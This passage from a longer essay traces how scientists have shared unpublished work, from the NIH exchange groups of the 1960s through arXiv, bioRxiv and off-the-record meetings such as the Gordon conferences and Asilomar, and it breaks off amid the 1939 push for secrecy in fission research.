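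An editorial in *Nature* that summer listed the defects of the memos as "inaccessibility, impermanence, illiteracy, uneven quality, and lack of considered judgment", and suggested that the NIH should help journals become more efficient instead. Philip Abelson, the editor of *Science*, called the memos "shoddy merchandise" and thought some scientists wanted to escape a discipline on which the integrity of science depended. He also pointed out that the NIH was by then taking almost as long to send out a memo as *Science* took to print a paper.

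Some of these objections were sound. Nobody had refereed the memos, the bill was rising steeply and the NIH had fallen behind. The NIH could have answered the complaint about a selected circle by admitting more people or sending copies to libraries, but wider circulation would have made the problem of unrefereed publication worse. Only closing the groups could have satisfied both objections.

The fear that members would give up journals has little support in the final questionnaire. About 91% of those who answered the question said they still read journals as before. Heenan and Weeks put the figure at 58%, because they counted only people who ticked no other box about their reading, such as the one for looking up the published versions of memos. That seems too strict, since someone who looks up the published version is still using the journal. But libraries paid for many of the subscriptions,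 and researchers' habits are a poor guide to what a library would do when its budget was cut.

Defenders of the groups also wrote in. Michael Woodruff, a professor at Edinburgh and a member of the immunopathology group, said it had been of "enormous value" to him. He argued that publication was too slow, that selection by referees had serious faults of its own, and that keeping up with even one narrow field could mean regularly checking several dozen journals. *Nature* reported seven letters in favour of the groups and one against, but noted that the chair of the blood-clotting group had urged its members to write.

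### Vienna and the closure

In September 1966 editors from thirteen leading biochemical journals met in Vienna. They agreed to stop accepting papers that had circulated through the groups, and to bar authors from circulating papers that a journal had already accepted. Most of the editors had not consulted their societies or editorial boards. Few biologists would risk sending the groups a memo after that, since nearly all of them needed journal articles to get a job or a grant.

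In November the NIH announced that it would close the groups. It stopped accepting memos on 1 February 1967 and ended the scheme a month later. It said that the experiment had shown the idea to be workable and that the groups had outgrown its facilities. Cobb blames the editors. Given the costs, the NIH would probably have had to shrink or redesign the scheme soon anyway, but without the ban it could have tried smaller groups, subscriptions or copies for libraries.

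Green thought the editors' stated reasons hid their real one, which was that they were "apprehensive that the status and prestige of the journals would be downgraded" if members got the same papers earlier elsewhere. He was not a neutral judge, but the timing gives him some support. In January 1966 Albritton had asked 39 members who were also journal editors whether the groups threatened journals, and most had said no. One of them was passing on the views of the same international commission of biochemical editors that met in Vienna eight months later. Between January and September the memos had not become any less refereed, but the nucleic-acid group, by far the largest, had started.

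The editors could reply that a paper mailed to 1,400 people is much closer to a publication than one mailed to 50, so they had an honest reason to change their minds as the groups grew. They probably had both motives. *Nature* certainly saw the groups as competition. In February 1967 it promised to cut its publication delay to a few weeks and "beat the IEG [Information Exchange Group] at their own game".

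Only the interferon group carried on, after 93% of its members voted to continue. It found support from the American Institute of Biological Sciences, limited memos to eight pages, shrank the print to save paper, and lasted until at least the late 1970s. With 250 members, it was cheap to run. Members read a lot of each other's work and reported seeing results long before the journals published them.

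### A privilege or a way of widening it?

The editors had banned only organised circulation, so private exchange could continue despite the headline on *Nature*'s comment about the closure, "Secret colleges end". Crick could still post a draft to Brenner, and any biologist with well-placed friends could still hear from them, but members without such friends went back to waiting for the journal.

It would help to know how many members were in that position. In their comments on the final questionnaire, members mentioned the exchange's value to geographically remote scientists 85 times and the contacts it had brought them with other researchers 48 times. Price and Beaver found that one group had a large floating population of occasional authors, which also suggests that it reached well beyond its core. But 75 comments criticised the groups' size or restrictiveness, and chairs may have admitted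 mostly people they already knew of.

The memos were a privilege denied to graduate students and anyone else whom the rules or the chair kept out. Closing the groups did little for these people, who still had to wait for the journal. They gained only if journals became faster, which *Nature* had promised because of competition from the groups. The closure therefore seems to have done more to remove a way of widening access than to end a privilege. The immunologists were right that a public agency should not serve a selected circle, but the obvious answer was to let more people in. A parallel proposal in physics would have sent copies to libraries.

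### E-Biomed

Biologists made no comparable attempt for more than thirty years. In May 1999 Harold Varmus, the director of the NIH, proposed a free online archive for biomedical research, modelled on arXiv. *E-BIOMED* (Varmus, 1999) proposed that authors could either submit a paper to an editorial board, which would have it refereed as usual, or post it as soon as two qualified people had approved it. Several thousand scientists would qualify, for example by holding a research grant, and they would keep out only "extraneous or outrageous material".

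The plan dealt with the immunologists' complaint about a selected circle, because anyone with an internet connection could have read everything. But authors would still have needed approval from two qualified scientists, and a newcomer might not know two. Varmus recognized this and wrote that the archive would have to find approvers for any author, "however remotely located or poorly known".

Varmus invited comments and put them online. Kling, Fortuna and King (2001), in *The Remarkable Transformation of E-Biomed into PubMed Central*, counted 224 respondents, of whom about 125 supported the plan and about 60 opposed it. Only nine were officials of scientific societies, and at least eight of those opposed it. Yet by the end of August the NIH had dropped the section where authors could post their own papers. The remaining part was PubMed Central, an archive to which publishers and societies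 supplied articles. They could wait up to a year after publication to do so.

Kling and colleagues give several reasons why the societies prevailed. One federation of societies represented more than 66,000 scientists, so a letter from its officers seemed to outweigh hundreds of individual emails. The NIH also needed the journals' cooperation, and the societies lobbied Congress to fund the NIH, paying for this partly with income from their journals. Society officials met Varmus face to face, while ordinary scientists could only write in. The 125 supporters were volunteers and may not have been typical of biologists, and the officials had not shown that their members agreed with them.

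*The Journal of Immunology* was again on the publishers' side, according to The NIH Catalyst (1999), the agency's staff newsletter, which listed it among the publishers on a panel about the plan. Opponents also argued that patients and doctors might act on an unrefereed paper that turned out to be wrong, and might trust it more because it was on an NIH website. This objection, which hardly arose in the 1960s, is serious for clinical trials but much weaker for most laboratory biology.

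### bioRxiv

The third attempt, the preprint archive bioRxiv, succeeded. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, a research institute in New York State, launched it in November 2013. In *The Story behind the Science*, co-founder Richard Sever describes how the founders spent much of their time winning over journal editors in private, because they knew the archive would be pointless if journals refused papers that had appeared there. They promised that bioRxiv would distribute papers but never referee them, so journals would keep their main job. Some still opposed it fiercely, including an executive from a clinical society who told the founders that it was "like giving a loaded gun to a toddler".

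Paul Ginsparg, the founder of arXiv, encouraged them by saying no community that had started posting preprints had ever stopped. But biologists had stopped circulating preprints in 1967, when journals gave them little choice. By 2013 arXiv had been running for 22 years without destroying the physics journals, which must have weakened the old fears.

The Company of Biologists began to accept preprints in its journals in early 2014 (Prosée and Brown, 2025, *Staying ahead of the curve*). Most other journals have since done the same. *Preprint policies across journals and publishers in ecology and evolutionary biology* found that 83% of 230 journals explicitly allowed preprints, and it cites earlier figures of 90% in the life sciences and 80% in clinical medicine.

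An online archive also avoids the NIH's cost problem. Mailing one memo to the whole nucleic-acid group cost about $600 in 1966. An archive stores one copy of each paper however many people read it, so its costs depend mostly on the number of papers. Sever estimates that a preprint costs about $10, compared with about $1,000 for a journal article.

bioRxiv had posted about 50,000 papers by 2019, and a sister archive for medicine, medRxiv, opened that year with stricter screening. Together they had posted more than 20,000 papers on COVID-19 by the time vaccines arrived. In 2025 both moved to a new non-profit organisation, openRxiv. Like the exchange groups, they have spread papers much more successfully than debate. They exclude opinion pieces, and Sever says that readers seldom comment on papers.

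Sever also reports an estimate by the biophysicist Steve Quake that science could go five times as fast if everyone posted preprints. That looks far too high for most laboratory work. If each study takes a year and has to wait five months for the previous study's result, removing the wait shortens the cycle from 17 months to 12, which makes research about 40% faster. A fivefold gain requires a wait four times as long as the study, which is plausible only for quick work such as some computational biology.

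Most biologists still don't post preprints. Prosée and Brown report that preprints made up 10.7% of life-science research in 2023, and Sever estimates that about 12% of biologists post them. Some funders, including the Gates Foundation, have begun to require them. Until many more biologists post preprints, those without the right contacts will see most new work only when a journal publishes it.

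## Physics preprints from private mailing lists to arXiv

Particle physicists also mailed each other unpublished papers after the Second World War, but they opened the practice to outsiders earlier and much more thoroughly than biologists did. Librarians did most of the early work.

### A privileged class

Physicists sent preprints to the people on their personal mailing lists. In the mid-1960s, more than two-thirds of the papers they shared still travelled this way, according to a survey that Roth cites. A 1970 survey cited in *Automating the Horae* (Reyes-Galindo, 2016) found about 3,000 new preprints a year in high-energy physics and "little attempt at any uniform distribution policy".

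Luisella Goldschmidt-Clermont, the CERN librarian, wrote in 1965 that this way of sharing papers produced "a privileged class", the people on the lists. She based this on observing physicists at CERN and didn't count how many people missed out. Some of those left out were established researchers. She noticed that physicists on short visits to Geneva often lost touch because preprints might go to their home institutions instead (Roth, 2026).

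Her own paper was nearly lost, as Vigen (2002) recounts in *New Communication Channels*. *Physics Today* accepted it, but then the editor changed and the magazine never printed it. Only a few colleagues received copies. The CERN library later lost its copy, and librarians elsewhere couldn't find one. The paper finally went online in 2002 because she had kept a copy.

### The CERN library's list

By the late 1950s the CERN library was collecting preprints and displaying them in its reading room, where only people in Geneva could use them. It received 51 in October 1958. Readers asked to borrow so many that the staff had trouble circulating single copies quickly enough.

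In January 1961 Goldschmidt-Clermont proposed that authors send their work to the library instead of to their private lists. The library would print each paper's author, title and abstract in a newsletter for physicists and laboratories around the world, and readers would write to the author for a copy. She expected everyone interested in a subject to hear of a new paper within a week or two. She wanted to give the whole field "the privilege which is, at present, enjoyed by the few".

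She also argued that CERN shouldn't rely on private circulation, because its founding convention committed it to spreading information. The immunologists who attacked the NIH groups started from much the same principle, that a public body shouldn't serve a selected circle, but they wanted to end the circulation rather than widen it as she did.

The library accepted internal reports and private communications as well as finished articles, in any language, as long as the abstract was in English. It did not judge their scientific value. Goldschmidt-Clermont reported that physicists were enthusiastic, partly because a public list would help settle arguments about priority by showing when a paper had really come out. She was seeking support for the project when she wrote this, so she may have left out some doubts.

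Two other laboratories soon had lists of their own. SLAC, the accelerator laboratory at Stanford, adopted CERN's method in 1962. The next year DESY, its German counterpart in Hamburg, began publishing a fortnightly index of preprints, conference papers and journal articles. At its peak the index had more than 300 subscribers, most of them institutions. Louise Addis, a librarian at SLAC, recalled (in Vigen's article) that librarians then had little idea how important preprints were and had to persuade authors to send them to a library.

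### The Physics Information Exchange

In 1965 the theoretical physicist Michael Moravcsik proposed a central Physics Information Exchange, similar to the NIH groups. Sam Goudsmit and Simon Pasternack, editors at *Physical Review*, opposed it. In an editorial that Garisto quotes, Goudsmit suggested giving theorists portable recorders to capture everything they said about physics, including anything "uttered in their sleep", and sending the tapes to interested colleagues. He said the resulting chaos might make it impossible to tell who had discovered anything.

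This is a reasonable objection to unlimited informal chatter but a weaker one to a central exchange, because physicists were already mailing thousands of preprints privately, and a dated public list makes priority easier to establish than a private letter does. Goldschmidt-Clermont had made this point about CERN's list four years earlier.

The US Atomic Energy Commission paid for a trial. To save money, the exchange sent out a weekly list of preprints instead of the papers themselves. Garisto reports that the trial's success led to *Preprints in Particles and Fields*, a weekly list that Addis started at SLAC in 1969. Hundreds of physicists paid to receive it by airmail, and it lasted until 1993. To placate journal editors, it also listed "anti-preprints", preprints that journals had since published.

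### Why the list lasted longer than the copies

The NIH groups were expensive because the number of copies grew with the square of the membership. A weekly list takes only 52 mailings per member a year, however many papers members write. If the NIH's nucleic-acid group had sent a weekly list, and each issue had cost as much to print and post as one paper, its annual bill would have been about $31,000 instead of $470,000.

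Some of that saving would have come at the expense of authors and readers. Members of the group read about a third of the papers they received. If they had requested only those papers, each author would have had to post about 490 copies, though far fewer people would probably have written in. When psychologists circulated a list of forthcoming papers, each author who responded had received about four inquiries on average. A list was therefore a much cheaper way to announce papers than to distribute them.

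Lists were also less of a threat to journals because they contained no unrefereed articles that a scientist might read instead of the published version, and the anti-preprints pointed readers to the journals. Editors of biochemistry journals had closed the biology groups by refusing papers that had circulated through them, but nothing similar stopped the physics lists.

The two fields also differed in other ways. In *Predecessors of preprint servers*, Till (2001) credits several factors for physicists' move from paper to electronic preprints. Garisto quotes Till's description of particle physicists as a close community of "voracious readers" who were already used to using preprints. They also had large laboratories whose libraries could pay staff to compile lists. The interferon group, with only 250 members, mailed full papers until at least the late 1970s. The list format explains well how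 the physics schemes could afford to grow, but not why physicists wanted them so much.

The lists did not end private mailing either. The physicist Paul Ginsparg wrote in *First steps toward electronic research communication* (1994) that since the mid-1970s theorists had learned of new results mainly from printed preprints mailed to large distribution lists. The larger groups typically spent $15,000 to $20,000 a year on copying, postage and labour. A small department could hardly have afforded that, so its members would have had trouble getting their work read and obtaining other people's.

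### From Cohn's email list to arXiv

In the autumn of 1989 Joanne Cohn, a postdoc at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, couldn't go to a string theory conference and asked Ginsparg for some of the papers. He emailed her the TeX files. TeX is a typesetting program whose files are plain text, so even papers full of equations were easy to email. Cohn forwarded the files to other people in the field, most of whom knew each other. One of them asked for a recent paper by Edward Witten, a leading string theorist, and Cohn walked down the hall to get it.

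Cohn told Physics Today (2021) that many people were eager for leaders such as Witten to see their work, so they sent in their papers. Everyone else on the list could then read them, including physicists who were younger, less well connected or in other countries. The list widened access, but it depended on a well-placed insider willing to share.

By August 1991 the list had about 180 members, according to Garisto, and Cohn could no longer handle all the requests individually. Ginsparg said he started with 160 addresses. Emailing complete papers to everyone also filled disk space, which was expensive at the time. Ginsparg, then at Los Alamos National Laboratory, offered to automate the list and wrote the first scripts in a day or so.

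His system, now called arXiv, emailed subscribers a daily list of new titles and abstracts. Anyone who wanted a paper sent a command by email, and the computer emailed it to them. Twenty-five years earlier, the Physics Information Exchange had made the same change from sending everyone full copies to sending a list and offering copies on request. But with arXiv, authors didn't have to mail the copies, and readers didn't have to wait for them to reply.

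Ginsparg had planned the archive as a stopgap that would last about three months and handle about a hundred papers a year. Witten posted a paper on the third day, and Ginsparg told Garisto "that was when the entire community joined". By 1994 this first archive had 3,600 regular users. Storing a year of its papers cost about $70, less than half a per cent of what one large group had been spending on its mailings.

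### Who can read

Ginsparg wrote in *Preprint Déjà Vu* (2017) that he had wanted to remove some of the "inadvertent unfairness" of paper preprints, which reached people at different times because of "geography or institutional hierarchy". arXiv has largely done this for readers, since anyone with an internet connection can read a paper for free as soon as it appears there. By 2009, over 95% of the articles in high-energy physics journals were also on arXiv. Physicists cite many papers before a journal publishes them.

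Ginsparg often heard from physicists in developing countries who no longer felt "out of the loop". We can't tell from grateful letters how many people gained or whether they published more as a result, but it would be surprising if such a large change in access had made no difference to them. Physicists who talk to a paper's author still hear about the result before it is on arXiv.

### Who can post

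Librarians had to decide what belonged on their lists. CERN's always included theoretical particle physics and high-energy experiments. It considered papers on accelerators, mathematics or cosmic rays case by case, and never took low-energy physics, chemistry or plasma physics. Goldschmidt-Clermont judged a subject mainly by how many researchers at CERN were interested in it, so a topic that mattered mostly to small groups elsewhere could be left out. Roth argues that this made CERN the centre of the field's communication, and that a place on the list became a sign of membership. The library acknowledged in its 1965 manual that rejecting borderline material was "inevitably somewhat arbitrary". Roth documents the rules but doesn't count the papers they excluded.

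On arXiv, authors may need an endorsement from an established author in a subject area before they first submit to it. The endorser vouches that they belong in the area but doesn't referee the paper. Ginsparg told Reyes-Galindo that he regarded the community as "our friends and the friends of our friends", in a generalised sense, a description that would also fit an invisible college.

Newcomers to arXiv long needed only an email address from a recognised institution to submit papers. Since January 2026, first-time authors have also needed an endorsement from someone in their field, a change meant to stop a rise in fraudulent submissions, Library Learning Space (2026) reports. In mathematics, authors may still receive an endorsement automatically if they have an institutional address and have registered as an author of a paper that a colleague submitted, according to *Math Endorsement*. A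 student who has written a paper with a supervisor can therefore become eligible to submit without asking anyone for an endorsement.

The change made little difference to researchers without an institutional address, because they already needed an endorser. Newcomers at universities where nobody in their field posts on arXiv probably lost the most. They used to qualify because of where they worked, and now they have to know an endorser or persuade a stranger. The plan for E-Biomed included a promise to find approvers for unknown authors, but arXiv mostly leaves the search to the author. It marks which authors of existing papers can endorse, and it tells newcomers not to email large numbers of them at once. In *Open Letter* (2026), which gives one side of a single case, an independent researcher who asked for an accommodation because of a disability reports that arXiv replied, "we cannot make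 exceptions".

Other rules have become stricter too:

- In autumn 2025 arXiv began to require peer review before it would accept review articles and position papers in computer science.
- In November 2025 it announced that papers in other languages would need an English translation. A mathematics blogger at idrissi.eu called this "a soft ban on non-English scientific publishing". CERN's list had asked only for an English abstract.
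- In 2026 it introduced a one-year suspension for authors who leave clear signs of unchecked AI output in a paper, such as references to papers that don't exist. Some of them must then get about three papers through peer review before they can post freely again, according to CERN Courier (2026). Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, as Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports.
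- In October 2026 it limited each person to two submissions a month.

*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) explains the monthly limit by citing the growth in arXiv submissions, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. arXiv also received almost 9,000 support tickets in the latter month, and its moderators are volunteers. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and decides what to expect of authors who use AI.

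The limit of two papers a month applies to each submitter, so a team of ten can post twenty. telescoper (2026), a science blogger, expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns submitting. theHigherGeometer (2026) noted on Mastodon that rejected papers count towards the total. This is harder on newcomers if moderators reject their papers more often. Avasthi (2026) objects that moderators' time now determines how much science goes on record each month, even though researchers using AI can get from a question to a result in days.

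That is a fair criticism, but so far the limit hasn't reduced total submissions. arXiv received a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). If arXiv enforced the limit fully, at least 21,000 different people must have submitted something that month, so a small number of prolific authors can't account for most of the volume. The endorsement rule seems a much bigger obstacle to an outsider, who rarely has three papers to submit in one month but may well not know an endorser.

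### Who gets noticed

A listed paper can still go unread. At DESY, physicists gave each paper in the index subject keywords. Roth found that mainstream papers got more of them, which made those papers easier to find and perhaps made others look less relevant. Some of the extra keywords may have been accurate, since a paper on a central topic can bear on more subjects than one on an obscure topic. But unusual papers needed keywords more, because fewer people would have heard of them from colleagues.

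Screening on arXiv varies considerably by category. Reyes-Galindo reports that moderators rejected just under 1% of physics submissions in the year to June 2015, and one of the five moderators he interviewed had rejected about three to five in ten years. CERN Courier reports that rejections have risen since. The 1% figure also excludes authors who couldn't get an endorsement, because their papers never reached a moderator.

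Moderators moved papers to another category much more often than they rejected them. Some went to "general physics", which looks like an ordinary subject but is used for papers that moderators think no specialists want. Physicists online describe it as a trash bin or a section nobody looks at. Ginsparg said that ending up there was "not a devastating black mark", though it did look odd.

Software helps decide which papers moderators examine closely. One filter checks whether a paper's technical vocabulary fits any known subject. Another looks at how often the author uses very common words, a pattern people pick up by reading and writing papers in a field. Ginsparg built the vocabulary filter to sort papers by topic and was surprised that it also picked out fringe work. Writing like a physicist is partly tacit knowledge, so the filters could flag a sound paper by a self-taught author but miss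 a weak one by a university physicist. Moderators also told Reyes-Galindo that they looked for familiar names and standard topics, and arXiv scrutinised people at recognised institutions less.

Nobody seems to have measured how many good papers end up in general physics. Most of the papers the filters catch may well deserve to be caught, and without the filters readers would have to sort the papers themselves. One useful check would be to give specialists a random sample of these papers, without the authors' names, and ask how many they would have wanted to see.

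The growth in submissions probably makes it harder for strangers to get noticed, even if arXiv treats everyone equally. Suppose a physicist has time to read 20 papers a month and always reads the 10 by people she knows, which leaves time for 10 by strangers. If the number of papers by strangers doubles, the chance that she reads any one of them halves, but she still reads every paper by people she knows.

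## Off-the-record meetings and their rules

Scientists often describe results at conferences before they write them up. Some conferences have an off-the-record rule, which limits what participants may repeat, attribute or use afterwards. Organisers hope such rules will make speakers more candid, because a scientist may not want to describe a half-finished experiment if the description could be published the next week.

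The Gordon Research Conferences, a series of five-day scientific meetings, consider everything participants present to be private. The Chatham House Rule, from a foreign affairs institute in London, lets participants use what they hear as long as they don't reveal who said it.

### The Gordon policy

The conferences grew out of summer chemistry courses at Johns Hopkins University in the early 1930s, and Neil Gordon organised them through that decade. *A Distinctive Operating Formula*, the organisation's historical essay in Frontiers of Science, traces the off-the-record policy back to at least the 1937 programme, which restricted the recording of presentations and public references to them.

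Under Gordon Research Conferences' current *Policies*, anything in a talk, poster or discussion is "a private communication from the individual making the contribution" and is "not for public use". Participants need that person's written approval to quote or publish it, and written consent to record a talk or photograph a slide. Authors should not mention the conferences in their publications. The restrictions also cover blogs and social networks, and everyone must accept them to attend.

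The policy protects speakers much better against embarrassment than against being scooped. Its wording does not stop a rival from running the same experiment after the meeting, and speakers are solely responsible for protecting their own intellectual property.

### The Chatham House Rule

The Royal Institute of International Affairs, known as Chatham House after its building, adopted its Rule in 1927 (Chatham House, *Our history*). It already had a stricter rule, which the philosopher Bertrand Russell broke that March in an American magazine article, "British Folly in China". A Foreign Office official complained to the Institute, adding that Russell had misreported what a Mr Rose said but that this made "no difference" (BRACERS, the catalogue of Russell's papers, *Record Detail for 124786*, 2014). On 1 April the Institute told Russell that nobody could publish statements made there, and apologised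 for not having mentioned it earlier (BRACERS, *Record Detail for 124785*, 2014). The timing suggests a link between the incident and the new Rule, but neither catalogue entry makes one.

The Institute revised the Rule in 1992 and 2002, according to Citizendium's *Chatham House Rule*. Under the wording on the Institute's website in March 2001, between those revisions, participants were free to use the information but could not reveal the identity or affiliation of any speaker or other participant, or mention "that the information was received at a meeting of the Institute" (Chatham House, 2001). Chatham House's current wording omits this last restriction, so the 2002 revision presumably removed it. Readers can now learn what kind of meeting a claim came from, which helps them judge it a little.

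In 2001 Chatham House could discipline its members for breaking the Rule. Many other organisations use the Rule without sanctions, where it works only if people regard it as "morally binding". Chatham House holds most of its events on the record. It also has a stricter "off the record" option for meetings where the Rule doesn't give enough protection.

### A failed experiment

Suppose a biochemist tells a meeting that her laboratory spent eight months on a published method for purifying a protein and never got it to work. The next day, a listener has several options:

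| What the listener might do | Gordon policy | Chatham House Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel a plan to use the method | Allowed | Allowed |
| Warn a colleague who wasn't there | Unclear | Allowed, without identifying the speaker |
| Write online that an unnamed laboratory failed with it | Only with the speaker's written approval | Allowed |
| Name the speaker in an article | Only with the speaker's written approval | Not allowed |
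| Say in an article which meeting the news came from | Organisers ask authors not to | Allowed now, but not in 2001 |

It is unclear whether the Gordon policy allows a private warning, because the policy mostly concerns public use but also covers any "communication or sharing" of what people presented. Taken literally, it would prevent a scientist from telling her own students about a presentation that led her to change their project. Few participants probably follow the policy that strictly.

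Leaving out the name doesn't protect a speaker much in a small specialty. If only two laboratories work on a protein, anyone who reads that one of them failed has an even chance of guessing which. The listener can also leave out the protein, but that makes the warning less useful. The Chatham House Rule works better for opinions that many attendees might hold than for results that only one laboratory could have produced.

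An outsider who reads the anonymous warning also can't ask the speaker what went wrong. This matters because competent people can fail repeatedly with a sound method, as the Glasgow physicists did when they first tried to measure the Q of sapphire.

The stricter rule is better for the field only if it makes speakers a lot more candid. Suppose that n laboratories at the meeting and m elsewhere are about to waste six months on the method, and that under the Chatham House Rule the news reaches a share r of the absent ones. If everyone obeys the Gordon policy, it reaches none of them. The Gordon policy then saves more time on average only if

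p_G / p_C > 1 + r × m / n

where p_G and p_C are the probabilities that the speaker mentions the failure under the Gordon policy and the Chatham House Rule. With five laboratories present and 15 absent, speakers must be more than four times as likely to mention it if the news would otherwise reach everyone. If it would reach only a fifth of the absent laboratories, 1.6 times is enough. Strict privacy therefore costs the field least when news would not have travelled far anyway.

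### Getting into a Gordon conference

Scientists apply to a specific Gordon Research Conference and can register only if its chair accepts them, according to the organization's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Undergraduates can't apply. Conferences in the 1930s had room for 60 people. The board later decided that 100 was ideal, and many sites can now take up to 135. Average attendance in 2005 was 114.

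Participants elect a vice-chair, who becomes chair of the next conference in the series and selects its speakers and participants. This stops one person from controlling a series for long. It also means that current participants choose who will control admission to the next conference.

In 2018, registration for a Gordon Research Conference cost $500 to $1,200, and attending cost $2,000 to $4,000 in total, according to eLife Ambassadors' *Gordon Research Conferences meetings*. The registration fee normally includes a room and meals. Students pay as much as professors do, unless the chair gives them money from the conference budget.

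The organisation has tried to widen attendance since at least 1950. Scientists from industry dominated the conferences at the time, and it set up a fund to help scientists from universities and government attend. By 1969 there were as many academics as industrial scientists, and academics later made up about 81% of participants. Rapidly growing federal support for university research also contributed to this rise. The share of participants from outside the United States rose from almost 14% in 1971 to more than 34% in 2005. Women made up less than 5% of participants until 1970 and 29% in 2005.

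In early 2025, Gordon Research Conferences' *Diversity Initiatives* listed a fellowship for first-time participants from underrepresented minorities in the United States. It also listed $1,250 awards for graduate students and postdocs from places including China, India and Africa, and $600 awards for faculty at mainly undergraduate institutions. At 2018 prices, $600 would have covered 15% to 30% of the total cost of attending. Chairs nominated people for both kinds of award, so a candidate first had to come to a chair's attention. By December 2025, Gordon Research Conferences' *Funding Programs and Initiatives* listed a single fellowship, open to any first-time participant who might be unable to attend without it.

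The organisation has also run a "Power Hour", an open session about barriers to inclusion, and Gordon Research Conferences now pair newcomers with long-time participants. These efforts may make a conference more welcoming, but they help only people a chair has already accepted.

Kalejta and Palmenberg (2017), in *Gender Parity Trends for Invited Speakers at Four Prominent Virology Conference Series*, found that women gave 30% of the invited talks at the Gordon conferences on viruses and cells from 1995 to 2017. Women were 41% of the participants from 2005 to 2015. Comparing the two figures exaggerates the recent gap, since women's share of the talks rose from 23% in the 1990s to 36% in the 2010s. Most invited speakers run their own laboratories, and women may be a smaller share of laboratory heads than of participants.

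Women were 35% of the speakers at meetings with female chairs and 24% at meetings with male chairs. Each figure comes from only six meetings. If women chaired more of the later meetings, some of the difference would reflect the general rise in women's share of speakers.

From 2007 to 2017, 59% of the series' invited speakers had not given an invited talk there before. But about 70% of the speakers its chairs chose over the whole period were also invited by at least one of three other virology conferences.

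### Reporters at Asilomar

At a Gordon conference in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described experiments he and Stanley Cohen had done that joined DNA from different sources. The participants didn't think they should keep this news private. By one account, Cohen had made Boyer promise not to mention the experiments. Fredrickson (1991) reports in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that someone called out, "Now we can combine any DNA."

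Two listeners worried about the hazards and asked the chairs for a discussion. On the last morning, the remaining participants voted to send a letter asking the National Academy of Sciences to look into the matter, and agreed to publish it. The letter appeared in *Science* that September and openly referred to reports at the conference, although the off-the-record policy was meant to prevent such references. If the participants had followed the policy strictly, they would have kept quiet about a possible danger to the public.

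The letter led to a voluntary pause in some experiments. In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume them. Paul Berg, the Stanford biochemist who led the organising committee, chose whom to invite. The organisers also invited sixteen journalists, who all agreed to file no stories until the meeting ended. They could use their own tape recorders to prepare their stories but could not broadcast the tapes.

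This was a compromise between a closed meeting and an open one. Outsiders could find out who had said what after only a few days. *Rolling Stone*'s correspondent later described James Watson calling for an end to the pause, and Maxine Singer immediately asking what had changed since he had supported it. The delay gave the scientists time to argue and change their minds before anyone quoted them. By contrast, the organisers of an earlier meeting at Asilomar, in January 1973, made no effort to invite the press but published the proceedings.

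The organisers in 1975 also taped the sessions for an archive. Any speaker could ask them to stop the tape, and nobody did. The debate was still fierce, which is some evidence that scientists can be frank on the record. But anyone nervous about the tape could have kept quiet, and it is easier to argue about safety rules in front of reporters than to admit to wasting eight months.

Letting reporters in didn't give other outsiders a say or guarantee public trust. Science for the People, an activist group, sent an open letter objecting to decisions made "without public participation", and participants never formally discussed it at the meeting. Fredrickson describes the first coverage as generally laudatory, but Time's *Doomsday* concluded that the scientists had fanned public fear when they thought they had calmed it.

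### Do the rules produce candour?

There is little evidence that privacy makes people communicate more openly. The Gordon organisation says privacy helps break down barriers to communication, and Chatham House wrote in 2001 that people usually feel more relaxed when nobody can quote them publicly. Both claims are plausible, but each organisation was describing its own rule, and neither compared its meetings with open ones.

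Gordon participants rate how cutting-edge the talks are, and a conference may be cancelled if fewer than 80% of them return the survey. But they chose to come, and they haven't seen the same conference without the off-the-record policy. Even if the talks are unusually candid, the cause might be the small number of attendees, the remote sites or the free afternoons.

A better test would compare the same scientists under different rules. About 200 of the 286 invited speakers in the Gordon virology series also gave invited talks at one of the other three conferences. Researchers could find those who spoke at a Gordon conference and one of the others in the same year, and count the unpublished results and failures they mentioned at each. They would need the speakers' consent, since the Gordon policy forbids recording without it. An organiser could also randomly assign sessions to one rule or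 the other.

Until someone does this, the case for privacy rests mostly on common sense. People think better when they can say something wrong without having to defend it for years, and early ideas are often wrong. Boyer's talk also shows that participants at a closed meeting sometimes hear important results before publication, though he might have shared them at an open one too.

The objection is that participants leave with knowledge that others can neither cite nor check. A scientist may abandon a theory because of a Gordon talk and be unable to explain why in print. A referee may reject a paper because of a result the author has never heard of and so can't answer. The problem is usually temporary for successful work, because the organisation encourages speakers to publish under their own names. But a speaker has little reason to write up a failed experiment, so outsiders may never hear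 of it.

Participants can already ask a speaker for written permission, but each has to think of it and make the request. It would be easier for the chair to ask every speaker, at the end of each session, which results people may repeat and whether they may name the speaker. Some speakers would refuse, but if the biochemist agreed, the 15 absent laboratories could each be spared six months' work.

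## Classified and company research before AI

Off-the-record rules depend mostly on participants' goodwill, but a government can prosecute people who reveal its secrets, and a company can fire employees who reveal its own. Researchers under these restrictions still exchange drafts and advice, but only with others who have the same access. Secrecy in nuclear physics began as a voluntary agreement among physicists and later became law.

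### Fission research in 1939 and 1940

In January 1939 physicists learned that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. If each split released enough neutrons to split more nuclei, the resulting chain reaction might make a bomb possible. Leo Szilard, an unemployed Hungarian refugee in New York, had feared something like this for years. In 1935 he had proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries (Weart, *Scientists with a secret*, 1976).

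Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" when Szilard asked him to keep fission work secret. He thought a chain reaction unlikely and believed scientists had a duty to publish. In March, his and Szilard's experiments showed that fission releases neutrons. After Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him, Fermi asked *Physical Review* to delay the papers.

On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, another refugee, cabled a plan to a friend in Frédéric Joliot's laboratory in Paris. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals wouldn't print them until it was safe. Authors would also send copies to cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark. In effect, Szilard and his friends were designing an invisible college that excluded the dictatorships. Leading British physicists and another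 American group agreed to the plan.

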